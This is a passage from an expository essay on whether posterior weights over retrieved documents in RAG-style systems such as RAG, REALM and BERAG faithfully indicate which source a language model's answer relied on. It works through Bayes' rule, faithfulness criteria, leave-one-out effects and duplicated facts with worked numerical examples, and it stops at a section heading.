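# Do posterior weights over retrieved documents faithfully explain which source a language model's answer relied on?

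## Document weights and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A language model writes text by repeatedly estimating the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training on large collections of text stores many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this store parametric knowledge, meaning whatever the model can state without any document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component called the retriever fetches passages that seem relevant to a question, and the language model writes its answer with those passages as part of its input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, using it for a system that searched 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

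Retrieval is attractive partly because replacing documents is far cheaper than retraining a model, and partly because it may let users check answers. In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argued that a model working from its parameters alone gives users little to check its statements against, whereas a retrieval system can show the text it fetched. Most systems that attach evidence to their answers draw on outside documents. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) lists 126 approaches that do so and 25 that depend on the model's parameters.

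Showing the retrieved documents does not establish where an answer came from, because the model can still use knowledge stored in its parameters. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions from real users, Lewis and colleagues' model correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A system that can only copy answers from passages would score zero on these questions. Clues in the passages may have helped with some of them, but the model probably answered the rest from memory.

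Some RAG systems compute a probability for each retrieved document and present these probabilities to show which source the answer came from. Whether they explain this faithfully depends on how the system computes them and on what one expects of an explanation.

### Concatenation and the document ensemble

A retriever usually returns several documents, and the system usually combines them by concatenation, placing them all in one long input that the model reads together. Asai and colleagues describe a shift in this direction. Early systems had special architectures and training, but developers now mostly put retrieved text into the prompt of an existing model. Reading everything together lets the model compare documents, or take a name from one and a date from another. But the model then produces a single set of next-token probabilities from the whole input, and those probabilities don't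 show how much each document influenced them.

A document ensemble runs the model once per document, with the question and that document as input. Each run produces its own probabilities for the next token. The system takes a weighted average of these predictions, picks a token, adds it to every run and repeats. The order of the documents makes no difference, whereas models given one long concatenated input tend to make less use of material in the middle. Processing the documents also takes less compute. In the standard design, a model compares each token with the others in its input, so the work of processing K documents of D tokens each grows with K²D² under concatenation and with KD² in an ensemble.

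In return, the ensemble loses the ability to compare documents, since each run has only one. If someone asks which of two films is longer, and the running times are on separate pages, no run has both. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in *BERAG*, a document ensemble that updates its weights as it writes, and suggest that averaging over combinations of documents would probably help. But the separation is also what makes the ensemble interesting for explanation, because each document has its own run with a weight that anyone can inspect.

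### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The weight that a document has before the system writes any of the answer is its document prior. It typically comes from a score for how well the document matches the question. The document likelihood is the probability that the model gives the answer when it reads that one document. Combining the two yields the document posterior, the weight after taking the answer into account. For a question x, an answer y and documents z₁ to z_K, Bayes' rule gives the posterior of document k as

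P(zₖ | x, y) = P(zₖ | x) · P(y | x, zₖ) / Σᵢ P(zᵢ | x) · P(y | x, zᵢ)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all K documents. In words: multiply each document's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to one. A system can do this once, for a finished answer, or after every token, with the posterior from one step serving as the prior for the next. The final weights are the same.

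In an example with invented numbers, someone asks when a museum closes on Sundays, and the system answers "five o'clock". The retriever has returned a guidebook page, which gives only the weekday hours, and a notice with the Sunday hours. The guidebook page matches the question slightly better on the surface, so the priors are 0.6 for the guidebook and 0.4 for the notice. Given only the guidebook, the model is mostly guessing and assigns "five o'clock" a probability of 0.2. Given only the notice, it assigns 0.9. The products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and they add up to 0.48, which is the probability that the ensemble gives this answer. The posterior is therefore 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25 for the guidebook and 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75 for the notice. The notice has the higher posterior despite its lower prior because it made the answer much more likely.

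The rule requires the weights to add up to one across the documents on the list, however useless those documents are. If the answer came from the model's parametric knowledge, the weight is still divided among the documents, unless the designers have added an empty document to the list to stand for "none of these".

### Faithful, plausible and merely correct

Suppose the museum system displays "notice 75%, guidebook 25%" beside its answer. This explanation looks sensible, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against relying on that quality. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful at all. For example, a program trained on explanations that people have written can produce a paragraph of reasons for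 every decision a model makes. The paragraphs will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst kind to have in such a case.

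Two of their recommendations apply directly to document weights. The first is to keep human judgement, including human-made labels of the right answer, out of any test of faithfulness. Labels record what a model should have used. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should identify whatever caused the error, but it would score poorly for doing so on a test based on labels. If a system's highest weights fall on documents that people have labelled as relevant, this shows that the system is good at finding relevant documents, but it doesn't establish that its answers came from them.

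They also don't assume that a method is faithful because it was designed to be transparent: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Their example is attention, the weights a model uses to combine different parts of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as self-explanatory, but later studies cast doubt on whether they were faithful. A document posterior has a stronger initial claim to faithfulness than a paragraph of reasons from a second program, because the ensemble uses such weights to average its predictions, but it is less clear what a person can conclude from them.

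Jacovi and Goldberg set no single test for faithfulness. They expected every explanation method to fail somewhere, because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves things out, and they asked for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a more concrete criterion, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Other tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanation, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. But the prediction criterion suits document weights well, because someone who knows that the notice carries 75% of the weight should be able to predict roughly what would happen if the notice were missing.

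A citation can also be correct without being faithful. A correct citation points to a document that supports the statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this link corroborative and notes that it would still hold if a different model had produced the same sentence. This is a good reason to doubt that correctness alone shows anything about how a particular model produced the sentence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) therefore require that, for a citation to be faithful, the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They call the typical failure post-rationalization, in which the model answers from parametric knowledge and then cites a document that happens to agree.

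*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models answer from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. The researchers took values, typically dates, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages, replaced them in the passages with false ones, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have had it in memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide. There is no single true rate, because the result depends on how strange the false value is: for one model, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as among the claims that followed the passages. Automatic checks of whether the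 passages supported the claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

The link between a citation and its source can be even weaker. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model which actor plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer at the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. The same thing happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 3% on a set based on web pages.

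### What "relied on" can mean

Someone who asks which document an answer relied on may be asking about relevance, meaning whether the document contains the information needed to answer the question. Relevance depends on the question and the document, not on which model answers, and people can determine it by reading.

The question may instead be about the document's share in the model's calculation. In a document ensemble, this share is exactly the posterior. The museum ensemble gave "five o'clock" a probability of 0.48, of which 0.36, or 75%, came through the run that read the notice. This is arithmetic, so no experiment could refute it. Under concatenation there is only one run, so the calculation has no such shares.

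The question may instead be how much the answer, or its probability, would change without the document. This is counterfactual reliance, and measuring it requires removing or altering the document and running the system again.

In the museum case, all of these single out the notice. They give different results for a question that Wallat and colleagues use as an illustration, the capital of Germany. Suppose the retriever returns an encyclopedia entry that names Berlin as the capital and a guide that praises Berlin's nightlife without mentioning that it is the capital. Almost any language model can answer the question without either document, so suppose it gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the entry and 0.97 with the guide. The priors are 0.8 for the entry and 0.2 for the guide. The table compares the two cases, assuming that when one document is removed, the other receives all the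 weight.

| Question | Document | Contains the answer? | Posterior | Probability of the answer with both documents | Probability without this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum hours | Notice | Yes | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Museum hours | Guidebook | No | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Capital of Germany | Encyclopedia entry | Yes | 0.80 | 0.986 | 0.970 |
| Capital of Germany | Nightlife guide | No | 0.20 | 0.986 | 0.990 |

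The encyclopedia entry is relevant and has four fifths of the weight, more than the museum's notice had. Yet removing the entry lowers the correct answer's probability by less than two percentage points, while removing the notice lowers it by 28. Someone going by the weights would have predicted the opposite order. The guidebook's share of the calculation is 25%, but removing it makes the correct answer much more probable, because the guidebook's run was pulling the average down. A share is never negative, so it can't show whether a document raised or lowered an answer's probability.

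The right sense depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to improve the retriever needs to know about relevance. A publisher asking whether withdrawing a faulty article will stop a system from repeating the article's error has a counterfactual question, and can't answer it from a posterior of 0.8.

### The claim about BERAG's weights

In the abstract of April 2026, Chen and colleagues wrote that their approach enables "clear attribution of document contribution". The abstract of a later version, from October, describes the posteriors as "strong indicators of individual document relevance". These two claims need different evidence. Comparing the weights with human relevance labels is enough to support the claim about relevance, but the claim about contribution concerns the model. If contribution means a document's share of the calculation, the claim is true of any document ensemble by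 construction and needs no experiment. But most readers will probably take it to mean that the document made a difference to the answer. Agreement with relevance labels cannot establish that, because the encyclopedia entry would easily pass such a test.

The newer wording is safer, but the body of the later version still contains the older claim. In a test where the documents are presentation slides, Chen and colleagues write that the posterior provides "an ordering of slides as they contribute to generation". They also use it to diagnose mistakes. Asked how many sponsors a presentation lists, the system answered three when the correct number was five. Because the posterior was concentrated on the correct slide, they attributed the error to miscounting. The slide's relevance alone doesn't support that diagnosis, which also assumes that the model got "three" by counting what was on the slide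 and would not have given the same plausible number for a slide with no sponsors.

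## The 2020 RAG model and its Hemingway example

Claims like those about BERAG's weights go back to the 2020 paper that introduced RAG. Lewis and colleagues used document posteriors to infer which passage each part of a generated sentence came from, then ran a small test of that interpretation. Most developers now concatenate the retrieved passages instead, but the 2020 model's arithmetic is simple enough to show what we can and can't learn from such weights.

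The model had two parts, a retriever and a generator. The retriever converted the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and scored each passage by the dot product of its vector with the question's. The system kept the highest-scoring passages, up to 50, and turned their scores into document priors. The generator, which wrote the output, was BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues trained the two together on inputs and correct outputs, without labels for which passage the model should use. This training aimed only to make the correct output more probable, so passages that raised its probability tended to gain higher priors. The retriever had already been trained to find passages containing the answers to two of the question sets, so its priors tracked relevance to some extent from the start.

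### One document per answer, or one per token

Lewis and colleagues built two versions. RAG-Sequence treats a single document as responsible for the whole answer. With yₜ for the token at position t, and the other symbols as before, its formula is

P(y | x) = Σₖ P(zₖ | x) · Πₜ P(yₜ | x, zₖ, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

For each document, the system multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, and only then averages over the documents. RAG-Token does the averaging first:

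P(y | x) = Πₜ Σₖ P(zₖ | x) · P(yₜ | x, zₖ, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here a different document can be responsible for each token, and every token starts again from the same priors.

Suppose a visitor asks for a museum's hours, and one page gives only the opening time, ten, while another gives only the closing time, five. Each page has a prior of 0.5. Given the first page, the generator assigns "ten" a probability of 0.9 and "five" a probability of 0.1; given the second, it assigns the reverse. If "ten" and "five" are one token each, RAG-Sequence gives the full answer a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under either page, so the average is also 0.09. RAG-Token averages over the pages at each token, so "ten" and "five" each get a probability of 0.5, and the full answer gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. RAG-Token therefore favors answers that combine documents more than RAG-Sequence does.

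RAG-Sequence gives each page a posterior of 0.5 for the whole answer, which is a fair summary but doesn't show which page supplied which time. RAG-Token gives a posterior of 0.9 to the first page at "ten" and to the second page at "five".

RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token scored almost the same on Natural Questions, where answers are short (44.5% and 44.1%). RAG-Token did better at writing quiz clues, which often join two facts.

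RAG-Sequence can't average token by token, so it generates candidate answers from each document separately and then scores every candidate under every document. For longer texts, Lewis and colleagues used a shortcut that sets a candidate's probability to zero under any document it wasn't generated from. Posteriors computed from these scores would give zero weight to some documents under which the answer was quite likely.

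### The Hemingway clue

In the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, contestants hear a clue and name the person or thing it describes. Lewis and colleagues reversed the task, giving the model a name and asking for a clue. For "Hemingway", RAG-Token retrieved five documents and wrote a clue that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* and then *A Farewell to Arms*. The paper's document 1 described Hemingway's wartime experiences as the basis for *A Farewell to Arms*, and document 2 named *The Sun Also Rises* as his first novel.

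The paper shows each document's posterior weight at each token as a heat map. Document 2 had a high weight at "Sun", and document 1 dominated when the model began *A Farewell to Arms*. But the weights flattened after the first token of each title. Lewis and colleagues suggested that the generator could then finish the title from knowledge stored in its parameters, without needing any particular document.

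An example with invented numbers shows how this pattern can arise. Each of the five documents has a prior of 0.2. The generator gives "Sun" a probability of 0.6 with document 2 as input and 0.05 with any of the others. The average is 0.16, and document 2 contributes 0.12 of it, so its posterior is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75. The generator then gives the next word, "Also", a probability of 0.98 with every document, so document 2's posterior is (0.2 × 0.98) / 0.98 = 0.2, equal to its prior.

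The same cancellation happens whenever all the documents predict a token equally well. If p is the probability they share, then

P(zₖ | x) · p / Σⱼ P(zⱼ | x) · p = P(zₖ | x)

because the priors add up to one. The converse also holds. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that a posterior equals its prior exactly when the likelihood doesn't depend on the latent variable, meaning the unobserved quantity in the model, which here is the choice of document. They were studying a different family of models, but their proof needs only Bayes' rule.

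So when the weights at a token return to the prior, removing any single document would not change that token's probability. In the example, removing document 2 lowers the probability of "Sun" from 0.16 to 0.05 but leaves that of "Also" at 0.98, even though document 2 accounts for a fifth of the calculation for "Also".

It is slightly misleading to call the weights in the Hemingway figure "flat". They looked flat because the retriever had given the five documents fairly even priors. If it had given one document a prior of 0.8, that document's weight would have returned to 0.8 in the middle of each title, and a reader of the heat map could easily have mistaken this for heavy reliance. Readers therefore need to compare the weight with the prior. REALM, another system from 2020, bases its measure of a document's usefulness on this comparison. The pattern also depends on RAG-Token starting again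 from the prior at every token. In BERAG, Chen and colleagues carry the weights forward, so document 2 would have kept its 0.75 through the rest of the title.

Flat weights also don't show whether the documents mattered collectively, because the posterior compares the documents only with one another and not with having no document. If all five had contained the full title, the generator might have copied it from whichever one it was conditioned on, and the weights would have been just as flat.

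### The check with BART alone

To test whether the documents were needed, Lewis and colleagues gave a BART model with no retriever the beginning of the clue, up to "The Sun", and it completed the title. When they gave it the clue up to the "A" of the second title, it also completed *A Farewell to Arms*. They concluded that the documents guide the text by "drawing out specific knowledge stored in the parametric memory".

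An explanation needs this kind of test. Lewis and colleagues used the weights to predict what a model would do without documents, then checked that prediction, which could have been wrong.

But this is a single example, and the paper doesn't report how it was chosen or how often other clues show the same pattern. The BART model was also not RAG's generator. It was trained separately, without documents, on the same set of about 97,000 clues, and it may have learned the titles from those. That would still be parametric knowledge, but RAG's generator was trained differently and might not have retained the same facts. Even if it had, the check would show only that the generator could complete the titles from memory. It could still have copied "Also Rises" while reading document 2.

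The bigger gap is that the check covers only the flat stretches, while someone who wants to know the source of the clue will look at the peaks. The natural test of a peak is to remove document 2 and see whether the model still writes "Sun", but Lewis and colleagues don't report doing this. Their interpretation of the peaks is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that document 2 names the novel and its weight rose at the right word.

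If the interpretation is right, document 2 determined which book the clue would mention, and the generator's memory supplied most of the title. A single weight for the whole title would hide this. In the invented example, document 2's weight averages only 0.38 over "Sun", "Also" and "Rises", although the generator would have been less than a third as likely to start the title without that document.

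### Answers that no document contains

With the Hemingway clue, the model used its memory to complete something that a document may have started. Lewis and colleagues also found correct answers on Natural Questions without such a visible starting point. RAG answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022), a larger study of RAG-Sequence, reported a lower figure. The model received five passages per question, and for 37% of the questions none of the five contained the correct answer. In 42.1% of these cases the model wrote something that was in none of the passages, and 11.2% of those answers were correct, which is roughly 5% of all the questions where retrieval had failed. The number of passages and the set of questions may account for the difference from 11.8%, but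 in both studies the model sometimes answered correctly when it could not have copied the answer.

The same researchers then took questions that the model had answered correctly with a name, date or similar item, and replaced the answer in every passage with a random alternative of the same type. RAG-Sequence switched to the replacement in 63.7% of cases but kept its original answer in 11.6%. In those 11.6%, the top-weighted passage would have appeared to be the source of an answer that it didn't contain.

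Much of this memory may come from the questions used in training. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) estimated that 32.5% of the Natural Questions test set repeats a training question in nearly the same words. They compared RAG with a BART model that had learned from the training questions but had no documents:

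| Test questions | RAG | BART without documents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a training question | 70.7% | 67.6% |
| New question, but the answer appears in training | 34.9% | 10.2% |
| New question and new answer | 24.8% | 0.8% |

On repeated questions, the documents add only about three percentage points. These questions resemble the earlier example about the capital of Germany, where a relevant document can have most of the weight but make little difference. The comparison doesn't show that RAG used its memory for any particular question, since it may have taken the answer from a document even if the answer was also in its memory. For new questions with new answers, however, memory is unlikely to explain most of RAG's success, because BART scores near zero on them. A test of document weights on Natural Questions should therefore report repeated and new questions separately.

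Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty document to the list as a remedy. They tested three ways of setting its prior, but none improved performance, so they left it out. They also noticed that on MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions, the model had learned to retrieve one set of documents whenever a question was unlikely to benefit from retrieval. These real documents seem to have served the same purpose as the empty one. A user who saw them at the top of the list could not have known that their high weights meant the system had found nothing useful.

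### Retrieval collapse

In preliminary experiments on tasks such as story writing, Lewis and colleagues found that the retriever sometimes learned to fetch the same documents whatever the input. The generator then learned to ignore the documents, and the system performed no differently from BART alone. They call this retrieval collapse and suggest two possible causes: stories may depend less on specific facts, and longer outputs may give the retriever a weaker training signal. They don't report how often it happened.

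A collapsed system can still compute weights for the retrieved documents. But because the generator's predictions no longer depend on those documents, each document's posterior weight equals its prior, and ranking by weight only reproduces the retriever's ranking.

Researchers already knew of a similar failure, posterior collapse, in models that generate each sentence from a hidden vector. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018) explain in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* that a sufficiently powerful generator can model the text without the vector, and training then does little to make it use the vector. Wang and colleagues showed that the posterior can collapse even when it is calculated exactly. In one of their examples, the data came from two distinct clusters, and a model with two clusters could reach the same training score in two ways. One solution recovered the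 real clusters. In the other, both of the model's clusters were identical copies of the whole data set, so knowing a point's cluster revealed nothing about it. By analogy, a high score on a RAG system's outputs doesn't guarantee that its document weights carry any information.

Collapse is less likely on factual questions, because a generator that ignores its documents can't use facts it never memorised. Lewis and colleagues' question-answering model had clearly not collapsed. They listed 82 positions, such as President of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the model who held each one, using Wikipedia from either date. With the 2016 version it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 version 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the dates didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The generator's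 parameters were the same throughout, so the documents must have caused the change. This is strong evidence of counterfactual reliance on the collection as a whole. But Lewis and colleagues replaced all the documents at once, so the experiment can't show whether the document with the highest weight changed the answer.

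## REALM's usefulness measure, and how a high weight can have no effect

Replacing all of Wikipedia can show that a system depends on its documents. Finding out which document mattered for a particular answer requires comparing each one with the other retrieved documents or with no document. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) makes both comparisons. It uses them to train a retriever and monitor its progress, not to explain answers, although it lists interpretability among the system's benefits. We can also use simple algebra on the same quantities to work out when removing a highly weighted document would make a difference.

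### How REALM learns which documents help

Guu and colleagues trained REALM mainly by hiding a name or a date in a sentence and having the system predict the missing words. The retriever gives each document z a score f(x, z) for how well it matches the sentence x. A softmax turns these scores into document priors by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A second network reads the sentence with one document at a time and assigns a probability to the missing words y. The system then averages these probabilities, weighted by the priors, to get P(y | x), using the same formula as RAG-Sequence. In principle the average covers all of the roughly 13 million passages in the collection, but in this phase of training REALM used only eight candidates per sentence.

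The training data contain no labels for which document the retriever should have found. Instead, each training step pushes a document's score up or down in proportion to

[P(y | z, x) / P(y | x) − 1] · P(z | x)

The fraction compares the probability of the correct words given this document with the average over all the documents. If that probability is above average, the factor is positive and the document's score rises, and if it is below average, the score falls. The prior at the end scales the adjustment, so scores change less for documents to which the retriever already assigns a low probability.

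Multiplying out the bracket gives

P(y | z, x) · P(z | x) / P(y | x) − P(z | x)

and the first term is Bayes' rule for the document posterior. The factor is therefore the posterior minus the prior. (Guu and colleagues derive this in an appendix, whose last line includes the prior once too often. The formula in their main text is correct.) In the museum example, where the notice went from 0.4 to 0.75 and the guidebook from 0.6 to 0.25, the factors are +0.35 and −0.35. They cancel because priors and posteriors both add up to one, so a document can gain only if another loses.

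One of REALM's examples is a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle can be constructed with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a "Fermat prime", with the word "Fermat" hidden. BERT, a language model without retrieval, gave "Fermat" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM gave it 1.0 when reading a passage that calls 257 a Fermat prime, and 0.129 on average over its eight candidates. The passage's posterior was therefore 1 / 0.129, or about 7.8, times its prior. The paper doesn't report the prior, so we can't tell how much REALM's prediction depended on this passage.

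The factor works well as a training signal. After this training, and before any training on questions, the answer appeared among REALM's top five passages for 38.5% of questions from Natural Questions, compared with 13.9% for a retriever without this training. Rewarding documents that improved predictions made the retriever better at finding relevant ones, without anyone labelling relevance. When Guu and colleagues hid randomly chosen words instead of names and dates, the figure was 24.2%, probably because many ordinary words are easy to guess from the sentence alone. The model then predicts the word about equally well with any of the documents, so the factor is close to zero for each of them and the retriever learns little.

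REALM also considers an extreme case in which the correct words have a probability of 1 given one document and 0 given any other. That document's posterior is 1, and the training step is the same as if a person had labelled it as the right document. In this case, relevance, share of the calculation and counterfactual reliance all agree.

In training, y is the correct text, but when a system explains its own answer, y is whatever the system wrote. A document whose posterior exceeds its prior may therefore have made a wrong answer more probable.

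### The null document and retrieval utility

Comparing the documents with one another can't show whether any of them helped. Guu and colleagues added an empty "null document" to each list of candidates, so that the weight had a consistent place to go when no retrieval was necessary. It also gave them a baseline. They defined the retrieval utility of a document as

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | ∅, x)

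where ∅ is the null document. The result is positive if the document makes the text more probable than having no document does.

Suppose the model in the museum example gives "five o'clock" a probability of 0.15 with no document. The notice raises this sixfold, to 0.9, and the guidebook raises it by a third, to 0.2. Both therefore have positive utility, even though the guidebook's posterior is well below its prior. The posterior reflects only how the guidebook compares with the notice, rather than with no document.

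These measures are closely related. A document's posterior divided by its prior equals P(y | z, x) / P(y | x), so ranking documents by that ratio gives the same order as ranking them by retrieval utility. What separates the logarithm of the ratio from the utility is

log P(y | x) − log P(y | ∅, x)

which is the same for every document. It measures how much the whole list helped compared with nothing. A system that never runs the model on an empty document can't recover this number from its weights, however carefully it computes them.

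A retrieval utility near or below zero is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. Guu and colleagues note that the document may be irrelevant, the missing words may be guessable from the sentence, or the fact may be so common that the model has stored it in its parameters. They used the measure mainly to track training. It rose steadily and predicted later question-answering performance better than the log-likelihood did.

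Researchers still use the comparison with no document. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025) subtracts the two probabilities, after some smoothing, instead of their logarithms. Its developers used a 7-billion-parameter model to score retrieved documents for up to 110,000 quiz questions. The probability of the correct answer rose greatly for about 70,000 question-document pairs, fell clearly for 150,000, and barely changed for 1.2 million. As in REALM, a negligible difference could mean either that the document contained nothing useful or that the model already knew the answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) applies the idea to the model's own answers. It counts only the tokens whose probability changes with the documents, because many tokens, such as the later words of Hemingway's titles, are near certain either way.

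### The effect of removing one document

Someone who asks whether an answer relied on a document usually wants to know what would change if the model had only the other retrieved documents, rather than no documents at all. Researchers measure this with the leave-one-out effect, which *AttriBoT* (2024) defines as the log-probability of the response with all the sources minus its log-probability with one source removed. *Atlas* (2022), an earlier retrieval system, proposed using the same idea to train a retriever. The method removes each document in turn, measures how much less probable the correct answer becomes, and trains the retriever to prefer the documents whose removal lowers that probability most.

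When documents are concatenated, measuring the effect of removing each one takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process the input again each time. A document ensemble runs the model on each document separately, so removing one doesn't change the other runs, and the effect can be calculated from numbers the system already has. The derivation below is not taken from the literature, but it needs only the definitions given so far.

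Let a be the document's prior, r its posterior for the full answer, and P the ensemble's probability for that answer. The document contributes rP of this probability, and the others contribute (1 − r)P. After the removal, the priors of the others add up to only 1 − a, so the system divides each of them by 1 − a to bring the total back to one. The new probability is therefore (1 − r)P / (1 − a), and the leave-one-out effect is

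log P − log[(1 − r)P / (1 − a)] = log[(1 − a) / (1 − r)]

For the museum's notice, (1 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.75) = 2.4, which matches the fall from 0.48 to 0.20 when the notice is removed (0.48 / 0.20 = 2.4).

The formula assumes that removing a document only rescales the priors of the others. This is true of the softmax in REALM and the one Chen and colleagues use in BERAG, because each document's score depends only on the question and that document. It isn't true if the retriever fetches a replacement. In RAG-Token, where the weights return to the prior at every token, the formula applies to each token and the effects add up. The formula also assumes that the answer stays fixed. If the answer's probability fell far enough, the system would write something else, but the size of the drop needed depends on the competing answers.

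The effect of removing a passage depends on its prior as much as on its posterior. If the Fermat passage had a prior of 0.12, its posterior was 0.93, and removing it would have cut the probability of "Fermat" from 0.129 to about 0.01. If its prior was 0.03, its posterior was 0.23, and the probability would have fallen only to about 0.10. Both priors are consistent with what Guu and colleagues report.

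The sign of REALM's factor, posterior minus prior, always matches the direction of a document's effect. Removing the document makes the answer less probable if the posterior is higher than the prior, makes it more probable if the posterior is lower, and changes nothing if the two are equal. But the factor is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A rise from a prior of 0.05 to a posterior of 0.14 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 are both 0.09, yet removing the document cuts the answer's probability by a factor of only 1.1 in the first case and 10 in the second, where the other documents together supplied just 1% of the probability.

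Philosophers of science use a measure of the same form to quantify how much evidence E supports a hypothesis H. *Measuring Confirmation* (Christensen, 1999) discusses this standard measure, P(H | E) − P(H), and another due to Haim Gaifman, (1 − P(H)) / (1 − P(H | E)). If H is the hypothesis that a given document was the source and E is the answer, the standard measure becomes REALM's factor and Gaifman's becomes the leave-one-out ratio. Christensen was not writing about retrieval, but he doubted that "support" in everyday use refers to any one of these measures, and the same is probably true of "relied on".

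An ensemble could therefore show the leave-one-out effect next to each document's weight with almost no extra computation. When K documents are concatenated, *AttriBoT* counts K + 1 passes through the model, one with all the documents and one with each document removed. An ensemble needs no extra passes, as long as it keeps the priors.

### Three lists with similar weights and different effects

The table uses three invented lists of three documents each to show how much a document's weight can differ from its effect. In "agreement", all three documents make the answer equally likely. In "one source", only one document makes it likely, and in "two copies", two do.

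| List | Priors | Probability of the answer given each document | Posteriors | Document removed | Probability before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | The first | 0.80, 0.80 | None |
| One source | ⅓ each | 0.80, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.91, 0.045, 0.045 | The first | 0.29, 0.04 | 7.3-fold |
| Two copies | ⅓ each | 0.80, 0.80, 0.04 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | One copy | 0.55, 0.42 | 1.3-fold |
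| Two copies | ⅓ each | 0.80, 0.80, 0.04 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | Both copies | 0.55, 0.04 | 13.7-fold |

Only the answer with one source, where the top document's weight is 0.91, depends heavily on that document. In the agreement list, the top document's weight of 0.90 is just the retriever's prior. A user who saw these weights beside the two answers would reasonably conclude that both depended heavily on the top document.

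As with the flat weights in the Hemingway clue, neither the posteriors nor the leave-one-out effects show whether the model already knew the answer or all three documents stated it. Adding a null document would distinguish these cases. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.80 with no document, every document has a retrieval utility of zero. If it gives 0.04, each document raises the probability twentyfold, and removing all three would lower it sharply even though removing any one would not.

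With two copies, the posterior misleads in the other direction. Neither copy has a majority of the weight, and removing either one makes only a modest difference, but the answer depends almost entirely on the fact they both contain. The leave-one-out formula can handle this if a and r stand for the combined prior (two thirds) and combined posterior (0.976) of both copies, which gives the 13.7-fold reduction. Multiplying the reductions from removing each copy separately would give only a factor of 1.7. Someone therefore has to know that the documents are copies before choosing what to remove. Shapley values are one way to avoid this requirement, because they average a document's effect over many possible combinations of the others.

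Duplicated facts are common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents where, for example, a chart and a sentence may give the same figure. In one set, each question came with 15 retrieved passages and images, and 52% of the questions needed a fact that more than one of the 15 supplied. An AI model did the labelling, and human reviewers who checked a sample found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the true share may be higher.

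They then tested what happens when a copy remains. Four models received six pages containing a fact and its copy, and the researchers covered the location the original dataset listed as the source. Between 76% and 94% of the answers that had been correct stayed correct, compared with only 20% to 53% when the researchers covered every known instance of the fact. Between 41% and 56% of the initially correct answers stayed correct when only the listed source was covered but not when all the instances were. Each model had only 25 to 32 initially correct answers, and the researchers had selected inputs with copies, so these percentages don't describe retrieval systems in general. The models also read all six pages together instead of one at a time. Still, the results match the pattern expected from the arithmetic for two copies.

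Yuan and colleagues argue that a source is correctly called "unnecessary" when it has a copy elsewhere. This doesn't mean that the answer didn't depend on the fact it states. Christensen makes a similar point with a walker who finds deer droppings in a wood and then a shed antler. The antler hardly changes the walker's confidence that deer live there, because he is already nearly certain, but it is just as good a reason to believe it as the droppings are.

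### What the posterior does measure

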